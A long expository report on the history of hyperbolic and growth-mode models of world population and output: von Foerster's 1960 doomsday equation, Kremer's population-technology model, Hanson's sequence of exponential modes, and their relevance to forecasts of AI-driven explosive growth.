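# From 1990s growth-mode models to continuous-takeoff arguments and explosive-growth reports

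## Growth rates, doubling times and the long-run record

Over the past ten thousand years the world economy has grown, and its growth rate has risen. Since 1960 a few writers have used estimates of human population and output going back to prehistory to ask whether growth might speed up sharply again. The earliest wrote about population. Since the late 1990s they have increasingly written about artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that machines able to do human work could restart an acceleration that stalled in the 20th century. Many economists think this unlikely and expect growth to continue at about its recent pace or slow down. Both sides use the same historical record, most of which is estimated because nobody measured population or output at the time.

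### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The estimates in this literature, like the world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, usually also adjust for differences in living costs between countries, so that a haircut counts for the same amount in Mumbai as in Zurich. The customary unit is the 1990 international dollar. In those dollars, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), puts GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000.

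The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. For a growth rate g, written as a fraction, the exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer. Output doubles every 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and every 2,300 years at 0.03 percent. At 30 percent the shortcut is less accurate, giving 2.3 years instead of 2.6. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which implies growth of about 3.7 percent a year.

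In this report, "exponential" means growing at a constant percentage rate, and so with a constant doubling time, rather than just growing very fast. An economy that produces 100 units and doubles every 40 years reaches 200 after 40 years, 400 after 80 and 800 after 120. Each doubling adds more units than the last, but the growth rate stays at about 1.7 percent a year. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises. If the same economy needs 40 years for its first doubling, 20 for its second and 10 for its third, it reaches 800 after only 70 years, and by then it is growing at about 7 percent a year.

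On a graph whose vertical axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase, exponential growth appears as a straight line and superexponential growth as a line that bends upward. When Roodman plotted gross world product since 10,000 BCE this way, the best straight line fitted badly because the data stay nearly flat for millennia and then rise steeply.

### Counting people before there were censuses

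To estimate output before modern statistics, historians multiply world population by average income per person. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is 4 million people times $400 a year, or $1.6 billion.

The commonly used population figures for the earliest dates come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 put humanity at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For the period since 10,000 BCE, most authors rely on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones based their prehistoric estimates on the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. They assumed that early humans lived at a tenth of that density, because humans ate meat as well as plants and most energy is lost at each step along the food chain. *Homo erectus* could range over some 68 million square kilometres of the Old World.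 If a quarter of that was habitable, the result is 1.7 million people. Later humans spread into the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled the territory, and the estimate approaches 4 million by 10,000 BCE. McEvedy and Jones used the population densities of Aboriginal Australians as an independent check.

That is a reasonable way to guess, and the book is open about it: "we haven't just pulled figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

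Five earlier authorities put world population in 1 CE at close to 300 million on average, but McEvedy and Jones chose 170 million. They based this mainly on their study of the Roman world, but added that the lower number better fits the rising curve that, in their view, everyone accepts as the shape of human population growth. The orthodox view at the time was that population was 300 million in both year 1 and year 1000, which implies no growth over those thousand years, whereas starting from 170 million implies growth of more than half. Using their figures to test whether population followed a smooth rising curve is therefore partly circular, since they favoured 170 million in part because it fit one.

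Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, reports that the rival series rarely differ by more than 30 percent where they overlap. He explains that authors copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. There is little agreement about the period before 10,000 BCE. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and substituted others, which Roodman thought no more reliable.

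### From people to output

The economic historian Angus Maddison spent much of his career estimating income per person. His world figures cover the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, then more closely spaced years up to the present. Roodman applies Maddison's estimate of subsistence income, $400 a year, to 10,000 BCE. Researchers at the University of Groningen keep Maddison's work up to date. Their *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2023) covers 169 countries up to 2022, but its early figures still depend on difficult choices, such as which year's prices to use when comparing incomes across countries. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examined the biases that three such price benchmarks produce.

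Maddison's world totals go back only to year 1, but a series by the Berkeley economist Brad De Long goes back a million years. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) takes its population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who had drawn on Deevey and on McEvedy and Jones. To estimate incomes, De Long used a pattern he noticed between the early 19th century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. This fits Thomas Malthus's theory that people who produce more than they need to survive raise more children until the surplus is gone. De Long assumed that the same relationship held throughout the past and used it to infer income from population growth. Because population growth in prehistory was close to zero, the formula gives an income close to subsistence, about $340.

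De Long then made a second adjustment, for the benefit of goods that did not exist in 1800, which ordinary price comparisons miss. He judged that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on such goods, so he credited the period since 1800 with an extra fourfold rise in income, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. His preferred estimate of world output in the year 1 is $18.5 billion, compared with $68.7 billion without the adjustment.

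Roodman rejected both steps. He pointed out that new and better goods also appeared between 800 and 1800, so there is no reason to correct for them only afterwards. He also argued that the relationship between income and population growth comes from the period when humanity was escaping subsistence, which makes it a doubtful guide to earlier times. Maddison's later estimates have income per person falling from $467 in year 1 to $453 in year 1000, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494. Still, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, describes De Long's and Maddison's series as the only attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice. It adds that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population before 1500.

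So nearly all the growth in the early output series is population growth. In Roodman's data, population rose about 110-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, while income per person rose by 56 percent. Since 1820, income per person has grown more than population, rising nearly fourteenfold while population rose about sevenfold.

Roodman takes rough error margins for the historical figures from a database built for climate modelling: 1 percent either way for 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. The broad contrast between ancient and modern growth survives large errors in the earliest figure because they are spread over ten thousand years. If output in 10,000 BCE was half or double the estimate, average growth from then to the year 1 would still be between about 0.03 and 0.05 percent a year, roughly seventy to a hundred times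 slower than growth since 1973. Errors of that size weaken claims about particular centuries much more, which makes it harder to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few sudden steps.

The growth rates and doubling times below follow from the output levels in Roodman's series.

| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 2.02 to 2.87 | 0.035% | about 2,000 years |
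| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 22.2 to 78.4 | 0.13% | about 550 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 78.4 to 120 | 0.04% | about 1,600 years |
| 1400–1500 | 190 to 274 | 0.37% | about 190 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31% | about 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
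| 1973–2019 | 16,009 to 73,640 | 3.4% | 21 years |

### Two patterns that point to different futures

Another Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), contrasts two readings of this history. One is based on world output over ten millennia. By Davidson's dating, GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next took about five hundred. Simply extrapolating this sequence suggests that the rise from 3 to 30 percent would take a few decades.

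These dates vary with the data series. Roodman's figures show growth of 0.31 percent between 1000 and 1100, followed by a decline, and no sustained rate above 3 percent until after 1950. De Long's preferred series passes 3 percent in the early 1920s. With either date, if the intervals had continued to shrink as before, growth would have reached 30 percent before the end of the 20th century, which did not happen. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) instead describes scattered pockets of growth before 1820 and a world economy that began to accelerate only after that year.

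The other reading is based on income per person in the richest countries, which economists call the frontier because they already use the best available technology and cannot grow by copying others. Income per person in the United States, the usual stand-in for the frontier, has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, through wars, electrification and computers. The Depression of the 1930s was the only large interruption. If that rate continued to 2100, Americans would be four to five times as rich as when Davidson wrote. World output would grow slightly faster because of population growth and poorer countries catching up.

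Both patterns can be true of the past, since they describe different quantities over different periods. They conflict only when extrapolated into the future. Davidson would rely on the steady 2 percent growth for near-term forecasts, because the data behind it are recent and good, and give the longer record more weight the further ahead the forecast extends. Choosing between them on better grounds requires explaining why growth accelerated for so long and then held steady at the frontier.

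Any such account includes the demographic transition, after which richer societies had fewer children instead of more. Death rates usually fall first while birth rates stay high, so population surges, as it did in 19th-century Europe. Then birth rates fall too. McEvedy and Jones, writing in the middle of the surge, noted that world population had taken 250 years to double to 1 billion by 1825, then 100 years to reach nearly 2 billion, then 50 to reach nearly 4 billion. But world population growth had already peaked, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half. In the United States it dropped from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Davidson dates the change to around 1880 in the leading economies. Until then, extra output fed extra people, who could produce and invent more, but afterwards extra output no longer led to more people. A central dispute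 is how much of the end of acceleration this explains.

In the debate about AI, "takeoff" means the transition from AI with a modest influence on the world to AI with an overwhelming one. (Economists use the same word for a country's first shift to sustained growth.) A takeoff might in principle last days or decades. AI that gained its influence by doing useful work across the economy would raise GWP along the way, so growth statistics would reflect the takeoff as it happened, but a single project that leapt ahead in private might not affect them until very late.

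This line of work began with Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in 1960 and continued with Michael Kremer in 1993, Robin Hanson in 1998, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, Paul Christiano in 2018, David Roodman in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2021.

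## Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to two thousand years of world population and found that, under it, the population would become infinite in late 2026. They began by disputing the usual model of animal populations, in which animals in a confined space compete for food. As their numbers rise, each finds less to eat, so growth per head falls and the population levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle.

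Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this need not hold for creatures that communicate, because they can form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population plays a single game against nature, and each extra member strengthens its side. They took the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that humans had moved toward such a coalition. So they assumed that the growth rate rises as some power of population, and estimated the exponent from the data.

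Their data were 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had discarded any that seemed to copy another. In the best fit, the growth rate rose with the 1.01 power of population, which is very nearly in proportion: twice as many people, twice the growth rate. The resulting formula is

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where the years left run down to 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, called the exact day a joke: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

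That Friday has now passed. United Nations projections, reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), put world population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83 percent a year. The table compares the UN's figures with those from the 1960 formula.

| Mid-year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, UN (billions) | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
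| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% | 0.9% |

Actual population fell below the formula's prediction around the end of 1993, and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, dates the formula's failure from about then. The growth rates suggest an earlier date, the mid-1970s, when actual growth had just fallen below the formula's rate. Population was then about 12 percent above the prediction, and the formula took two more decades to catch up, so its accuracy around 1990 was partly luck.

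Von Foerster probably did not expect his "doomsday" equation to come true. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing von Foerster's paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold the average family at just above two children. Global fertility is now 2.25 births per woman, according to the United Nations' *Our growing population*.

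### Why the formula reaches infinity

Let y be the size of a population or an economy, and suppose its growth rate is s·y^B, where s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. Multiplying the growth rate by y gives the amount added per year:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every size and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic. To solve the equation, collect the terms in y on one side and integrate from a starting size y₀ at time zero:

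y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = B·s·t

As y grows, y^(−B) shrinks towards zero, so the left side can approach y₀^(−B) but never pass it. The right side keeps rising with time. The two can stay equal only until the right side reaches y₀^(−B), and at that moment y is infinite. The date is

t* = 1 / (B·s·y₀^B)

Since s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, the curve goes to infinity after 1/(B × starting growth rate) years. If B is 1 and population starts out growing by 1.5 percent a year, that takes about 67 years, so a curve with those values in 1960 goes to infinity in 2027.

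The doubling times lead to the same result. Going from y to 2y takes

(1 − 2^(−B)) / (B·s·y^B)

years. The next doubling starts from 2y, which makes the denominator 2^B times as large, so it takes 2^(−B) times as long. Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, and infinitely many such intervals add up to a finite total.

If B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy of 100 units that takes 8 years to reach 200 will reach 400 at year 12, 800 at year 14 and 1,600 at year 15. The remaining doublings take half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, so they all fit between years 15 and 16. The growth rate rises from 6.25 percent a year at the start to 100 percent at year 15. An economy that kept doubling every 8 years would have only 400 units at year 16.

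With a smaller exponent, the same economy still reaches infinity in a finite time, but later. At B = 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and the economy reaches infinity after 27 years. At B = 0.1, it takes about 120 years.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The coalition argument was vague about how extra people make everyone else more productive. Kremer (1993) filled this gap with a three-link model in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

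The first runs from people to ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, and inventing it costs the same however many do. Suppose also that each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population. Then twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to population, p:

growth rate of A = g·p

where g measures how inventive each person is.

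Kremer wrote output as A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population, α is below 1, and the amount of land is fixed. Output rises in proportion to technology, but each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. With technology held constant, income per person, A·p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises.

The last link is Malthus's claim that population grows until income returns to subsistence. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write that technical progress in such a world leads to a "larger, but not significantly richer, population".

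Put the three together. If A·p^(α−1) stays at the subsistence level, then p^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A, which means that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If landowners' share of output is a third, α is two-thirds, and technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. Substituting the equation for ideas gives

growth rate of p = [g / (1−α)]·p

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, the value that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

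The prediction applies to the world or to any isolated region. It does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technology invented elsewhere.

The exact value of B depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer let the yearly addition to technology be g·p^ψ·A^φ, where ψ measures how research output rises with population and φ how far existing technology helps or hinders new discoveries. The exponent then becomes

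B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

In the simple model, ψ and φ are both 1. If φ is instead 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. Ideas are then harder to find, in the sense that keeping technology's growth rate steady takes ever more people. B falls from 1 to α, about two-thirds, but growth is still hyperbolic because better technology raises output, which raises births and so supplies the additional people. Once births stop responding to output in this way, the same equation gives steady growth. Jones's version can therefore fit both the long acceleration and the stable growth rates of the 20th century.

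Kremer also considered a model in which technological growth accelerates on its own, regardless of population. For the model to match the historical record, each doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase eightfold.

### The regressions

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, mostly using figures from Deevey, McEvedy and Jones, and the United Nations. He regressed the growth rate of world population in each period on the population at the start of that period. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model implies. Population level accounted for 92 percent of the variation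 in growth rates.

Most of that fit comes from the last two centuries, when both numbers were large. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the slope barely moved, at 0.50, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent. When he used eleven periods of about 200 years each, the slope doubled to 1.11, which he attributed to growth speeding up within such long intervals. He also estimated the exponent instead of assuming it was 1, and got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

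One worry is that the population estimates were shaped by the pattern they were used to test. Kremer thought they were not, because McEvedy and Jones seemed to see history as a series of jumps followed by plateaus. But the two had defended their low figure for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fit a rising curve. Kremer's comparison with other data answers the worry better. The economist Colin Clark's series starts at 256 million in 14 CE and declines slightly over the next six centuries, yet it gives a slope of 0.50, so the choice of ancient figures hardly affects the overall result.

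Kremer's finding that the growth rate rises with population depends little on the ancient periods, where the fit is poor. By his figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year between the year 1 and 1600. His table implies an average population of about 20 million in the earlier period and about 270 million in the later one. If growth rates were strictly proportional to population, the later rate would have been about thirteen times the earlier one, but it was only twice as high. Kremer attributed shortfalls such as those of the 14th and 17th centuries to shocks, including the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of the Ming dynasty. Shocks are a plausible explanation for single centuries, but they leave much of the shortfall over sixteen centuries unexplained. Hanson soon fitted the same kind of record with a few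 exponential stages instead.

### Five regions cut off from one another

World population data cover only one history, in which many things besides population also rose, so Kremer compared regions that had developed largely separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the larger regions should have invented faster and pulled ahead.

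When Columbus's voyages restored contact, the Old World did have the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even mainland tools like the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

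Kremer also used his equation to predict each region's population density in 1500. He set the strength of the feedback so that the prediction matched the Old World's actual density, then used the same value for the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
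| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The ranking is stronger evidence than the predicted densities. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120. The predicted density for the Americas is about six times too low, and matching the Old World's density takes a feedback roughly six times as strong as the one in his main regression. The calculation is also very sensitive to the strength of the feedback, since raising it by a further 1 percent would send the Old World's density to infinity before 1500. Kremer acknowledged this sensitivity and the "heroic assumptions" that the exercise requires.

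The odds of one in 24 also apply only if the regions were alike in everything else that matters, but they differed greatly in their wild plants and animals. Jared Diamond, whose 1993 article on Tasmania Kremer cites, made this difference central to his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Eurasia had most of the world's large mammals suited to domestication and many of its best wild cereals. The Americas had far fewer, and Australia had almost nothing that its people could farm or herd. On this account, the Old World had dense populations and advanced technology because it could farm early and well, not because it had more potential inventors in 10,000 BCE.

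Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from that of domesticable species, because larger landmasses tend to have more people and more species. Comparing Tasmania with mainland Australia helps somewhat. Neither had agriculture, so crops and livestock cannot explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools, but Tasmania's population of a few thousand can. Diamond gave this explanation in 1993. For the much larger gap between the Old World and the Americas, domesticable species are at least as good an explanation as Kremer's. The two may well have worked together, since farming let a region feed more people, who then had more ideas.

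### How far a formula that ends in infinity can be trusted

The hyperbolic equation gives an infinite population at its final date, which is impossible, so it must stop describing the world some time before then. By itself this is a weak objection to the equation, because a formula can be useful within a limited range. Engineers rely on the usual formula for a stretched spring within the range where it holds, even though it gives absurd lengths under a heavy enough weight.

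Kremer's simple equation gives infinite population in finite time, which he attributed to one unrealistic assumption, that population adjusts to income instantly. In his fuller model, births take time, so population lags further behind technology as technological change speeds up, and income per person slowly rises. Eventually income is high enough to trigger the demographic transition, and population growth falls. The simple equation is a good approximation only while technology changes slowly compared with the speed at which people can multiply.

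Used this way, the infinite date is a date before which the trend must end. In 1960 it was less than 70 years away, so births or deaths had to depart from the pattern of the previous two millennia within a lifetime. Births did so within about fifteen years. An analyst who had assumed a constant growth rate would have seen no reason to expect a break.

But we cannot infer from the deadline how high growth will climb before the trend ends. Data up to 1958 were as compatible with a peak of 2 percent a year as with one of 4 percent. Any ceiling has to come from outside the equation, and for population the most obvious one is biological. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the formula required the population to double every five years by 2016, which is faster than women can bear children. Roodman later added random shocks to the equation, which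 spreads the final date over a range of years but does not show where the equation breaks down.

A good fit to the past cannot show that acceleration will resume once it has stopped. Kremer's loop needs all three of its links, and higher output no longer leads to more births. Anyone who expects growth to speed up again has to name something else that increases with output and can do the work and inventing that additional people used to do.

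## Growth modes, Hanson's sequence of exponentials

The hyperbolic equation describes all of human history as one continuous acceleration. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described that history instead as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. He called these periods growth modes and named them hunting, farming and industry. Historians had long divided the past in roughly this way, but as far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted the idea to data. From his fit, he forecast that the world economy might switch to another mode within a century and then double every few weeks.

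Hanson wrote the first version of his paper on growth modes in 1998 and revised it several times in 2000, and his forecast changed with the revisions. The figures below come from the May 2000 version unless another date appears.

### Two million years in 54 points

Most earlier models of the very long run tracked population, but Hanson modelled output because wealth had outpaced population over the last century or so, making population a poor measure of what humanity could do. He expressed output as the number of people it could support at subsistence. For most dates he used De Long's preferred series, including its fourfold credit for goods invented since 1800. For the time before 10,000 BCE he replaced Deevey's figures with two estimates from a study of human genetic evidence: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That gave him 54 data points, 52 of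 them from the last twelve thousand years.

The evidence for the hunting mode is only three population estimates. Growing from 10,000 people to half a million takes 5.6 doublings, at about 220,000 years each. Reaching 4 million by 10,000 BCE takes three more, at about 250,000 years each. The two rates are close, so a single exponential fits them well, but two intervals are not enough to show whether growth was steady within either.

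Hanson's first model is a sum of exponentials, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A fast-growing term can therefore start tiny, remain a small share of the total for a long time and then come to dominate it. For example, if an old sector of 1,000 units doubles every century and a new sector of 1 unit doubles every decade, the new sector makes up about a tenth of the total after 75 years and more than nine-tenths after 150.

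Hanson needed four terms in his sum of exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The second, third and fourth terms became the largest in about 4700 BCE, 1730 and 1903, respectively. Three terms gave a visibly worse fit. But the 58-year term matched no obvious era, and Hanson suspected it was there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly to follow the slow speed-up of the last three centuries.

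### Sharp and gradual transitions

To get rid of the extra term, he replaced addition with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one and a is a number fitted to the data. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is very large, C is close to the larger of the two, and growth jumps when the new mode overtakes the old.

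The growth rate of C shows what happens in between. It is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode's weight is

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight starts near zero, passes one half when the modes are equal, and ends near one. It rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 4.4 / (a × difference in growth rates) years, so a smaller a means a slower transition.

Hanson's CES model has three modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as a reference for the period before them. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brains doubled relative to body size about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years.

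| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode | Transition power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

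With these values, farming's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent between about 6100 and 3650 BCE, which is less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from about 1800 to the 2230s, or nearly seventy of its doubling times. Under plain addition, industry's rise would have taken about 40 years.

Hanson's interpretation was that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming. Industry and farming are complements only in a relative sense. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, equals 1/(1 − a) in this formula, or about 1.1 for industry, so the old mode slows the new one down but never caps it.

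The date of 2020 caused some confusion. When Hanson circulated a draft in March 2000 that put it at 2019, the programmer Hal Finney asked how agriculture could still outweigh industry. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, since the world economy had been doubling about every 15. Hanson (2000) pointed out in a reply under the same title that growth in the middle of a transition is only half its final rate. A 6.3-year doubling time means growth of about 12 percent a year, and half that rate doubles output roughly every 13 years.

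On Finney's first question, Hanson concedes in the May version that the two modes cannot literally be agriculture and manufacturing. Under the model's parameters, world output in 2000 was about 590 times (2 to the power 9.2) what the farming mode alone would have produced, even though the farming term was still larger than the industry term. Because a is so small, nearly all output comes from the interaction between the two terms.

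Hanson looked for something that had been growing at the new rate before the economy as a whole did, and science was his best candidate. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years. He thought this was only weak evidence that organised research distinguished the new mode.

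### How much the close fit proves

By Hanson's measure, the average error was 1.8 percent for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7 percent for the CES model. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004.

Part of that advantage comes from flexibility. A hyperbola has three adjustable numbers, while four exponentials have eight, a size and a doubling time for each. The CES model also has eight, counting its two transition powers. A curve with eight adjustable numbers should fit 54 points more closely than one with three, even if neither describes the process that produced them. The early output figures are also very rough, so an error below 2 percent shows only that the curve fits the estimates.

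Roodman raised a more basic problem in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Any curve will fit the data if an unexplained error term can absorb the gaps. Showing that one model is better than another therefore requires stating how the errors should behave, usually that each is independent of the last, and then checking that they do. Kremer's was the only earlier work Roodman found that did this. Hanson did not, and by his own description most of the errors came from waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. In a wave that long, several neighbouring points miss in the same direction, so the errors are not independent.

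None of this makes the simple hyperbola plausible, since it implied that output would become infinite four years after Hanson wrote. But the comparison supports distinct modes less strongly than the figures of 1.7 and 10 make it appear.

### From past modes to the next one

To forecast, Hanson had to assume that something stays the same from one mode to the next. He chose the distributions of two quantities: how many times the doubling time halves at a transition, and how many times output doubles during a mode. If each new value is a random draw from the same distribution as the past values, then the past values are a sample of what to expect.

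Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the past speed-ups of roughly 250, 150 and 140 gives the paper's three estimates of the next growth mode's doubling time, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year and becomes about 67 million times larger.

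The precision depends on the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials starts from a doubling time of 15 years and has two much smaller recent speed-ups, so the same method forecasts doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Two models that fit the past almost equally well therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The CES forecast also starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached, and divides it by 140 or more. The fastest doubling so far took about 14 years, after the Second World War.

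The date of the next transition was harder to estimate. In the CES model, industry had already added more doublings of output than hunting or farming, so using those two as samples put the transition in 1976 or 1996. If industry added as many doublings as brain growth had, the transition would come in 2072. Hanson also counted only the doublings of each mode's own term while that term was the largest. Farming's term doubled 7.6 times in that period, hunting's 8.9 times and brain growth's 16 times. Starting from 2020 at 6.3 years per doubling, industry would reach those totals in 2067, 2075 and 2120. The sum-of-exponentials model gave dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

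Hanson's sampled dates run from 2032 to 2162, excluding those that had already passed. In one illustrative case, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6 percent, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### How the forecast changed between 1998 and 2000

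Hanson announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), posted to the extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. At the time, he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. The same month, he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), an article on investment and growth in which he estimated that a shift to much faster growth was about a century and a half away.

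On the list, "singularity" meant a burst of technological change too fast for anyone to see past. Hanson had a reputation there as a doubter, but in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (September 1998) he clarified that he had never denied that a singularity would happen. He had only complained that its advocates had neither defined it nor argued for it coherently. He considered the trend in doubling times the strongest case he had heard and gave it "substantial credence", though it lacked a theory of the cause. His best guess was that growth was limited by how fast the labour force could grow, and that AI would remove this limit. He soon turned this idea into a formal model.

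By 22 March 2000, Hanson had gone further. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he told the list that his revised paper "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century (Hanson, 2000). The title suggests some discomfort at agreeing with people he had previously disagreed with.

| Date of version or message | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
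| September 1998 | two years, perhaps with a more dramatic change a few years later | within a few decades |
| March 2000 | weeks | within a century |
| May 2000, CES model | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within a century |
| December 2000 | days | within a century |

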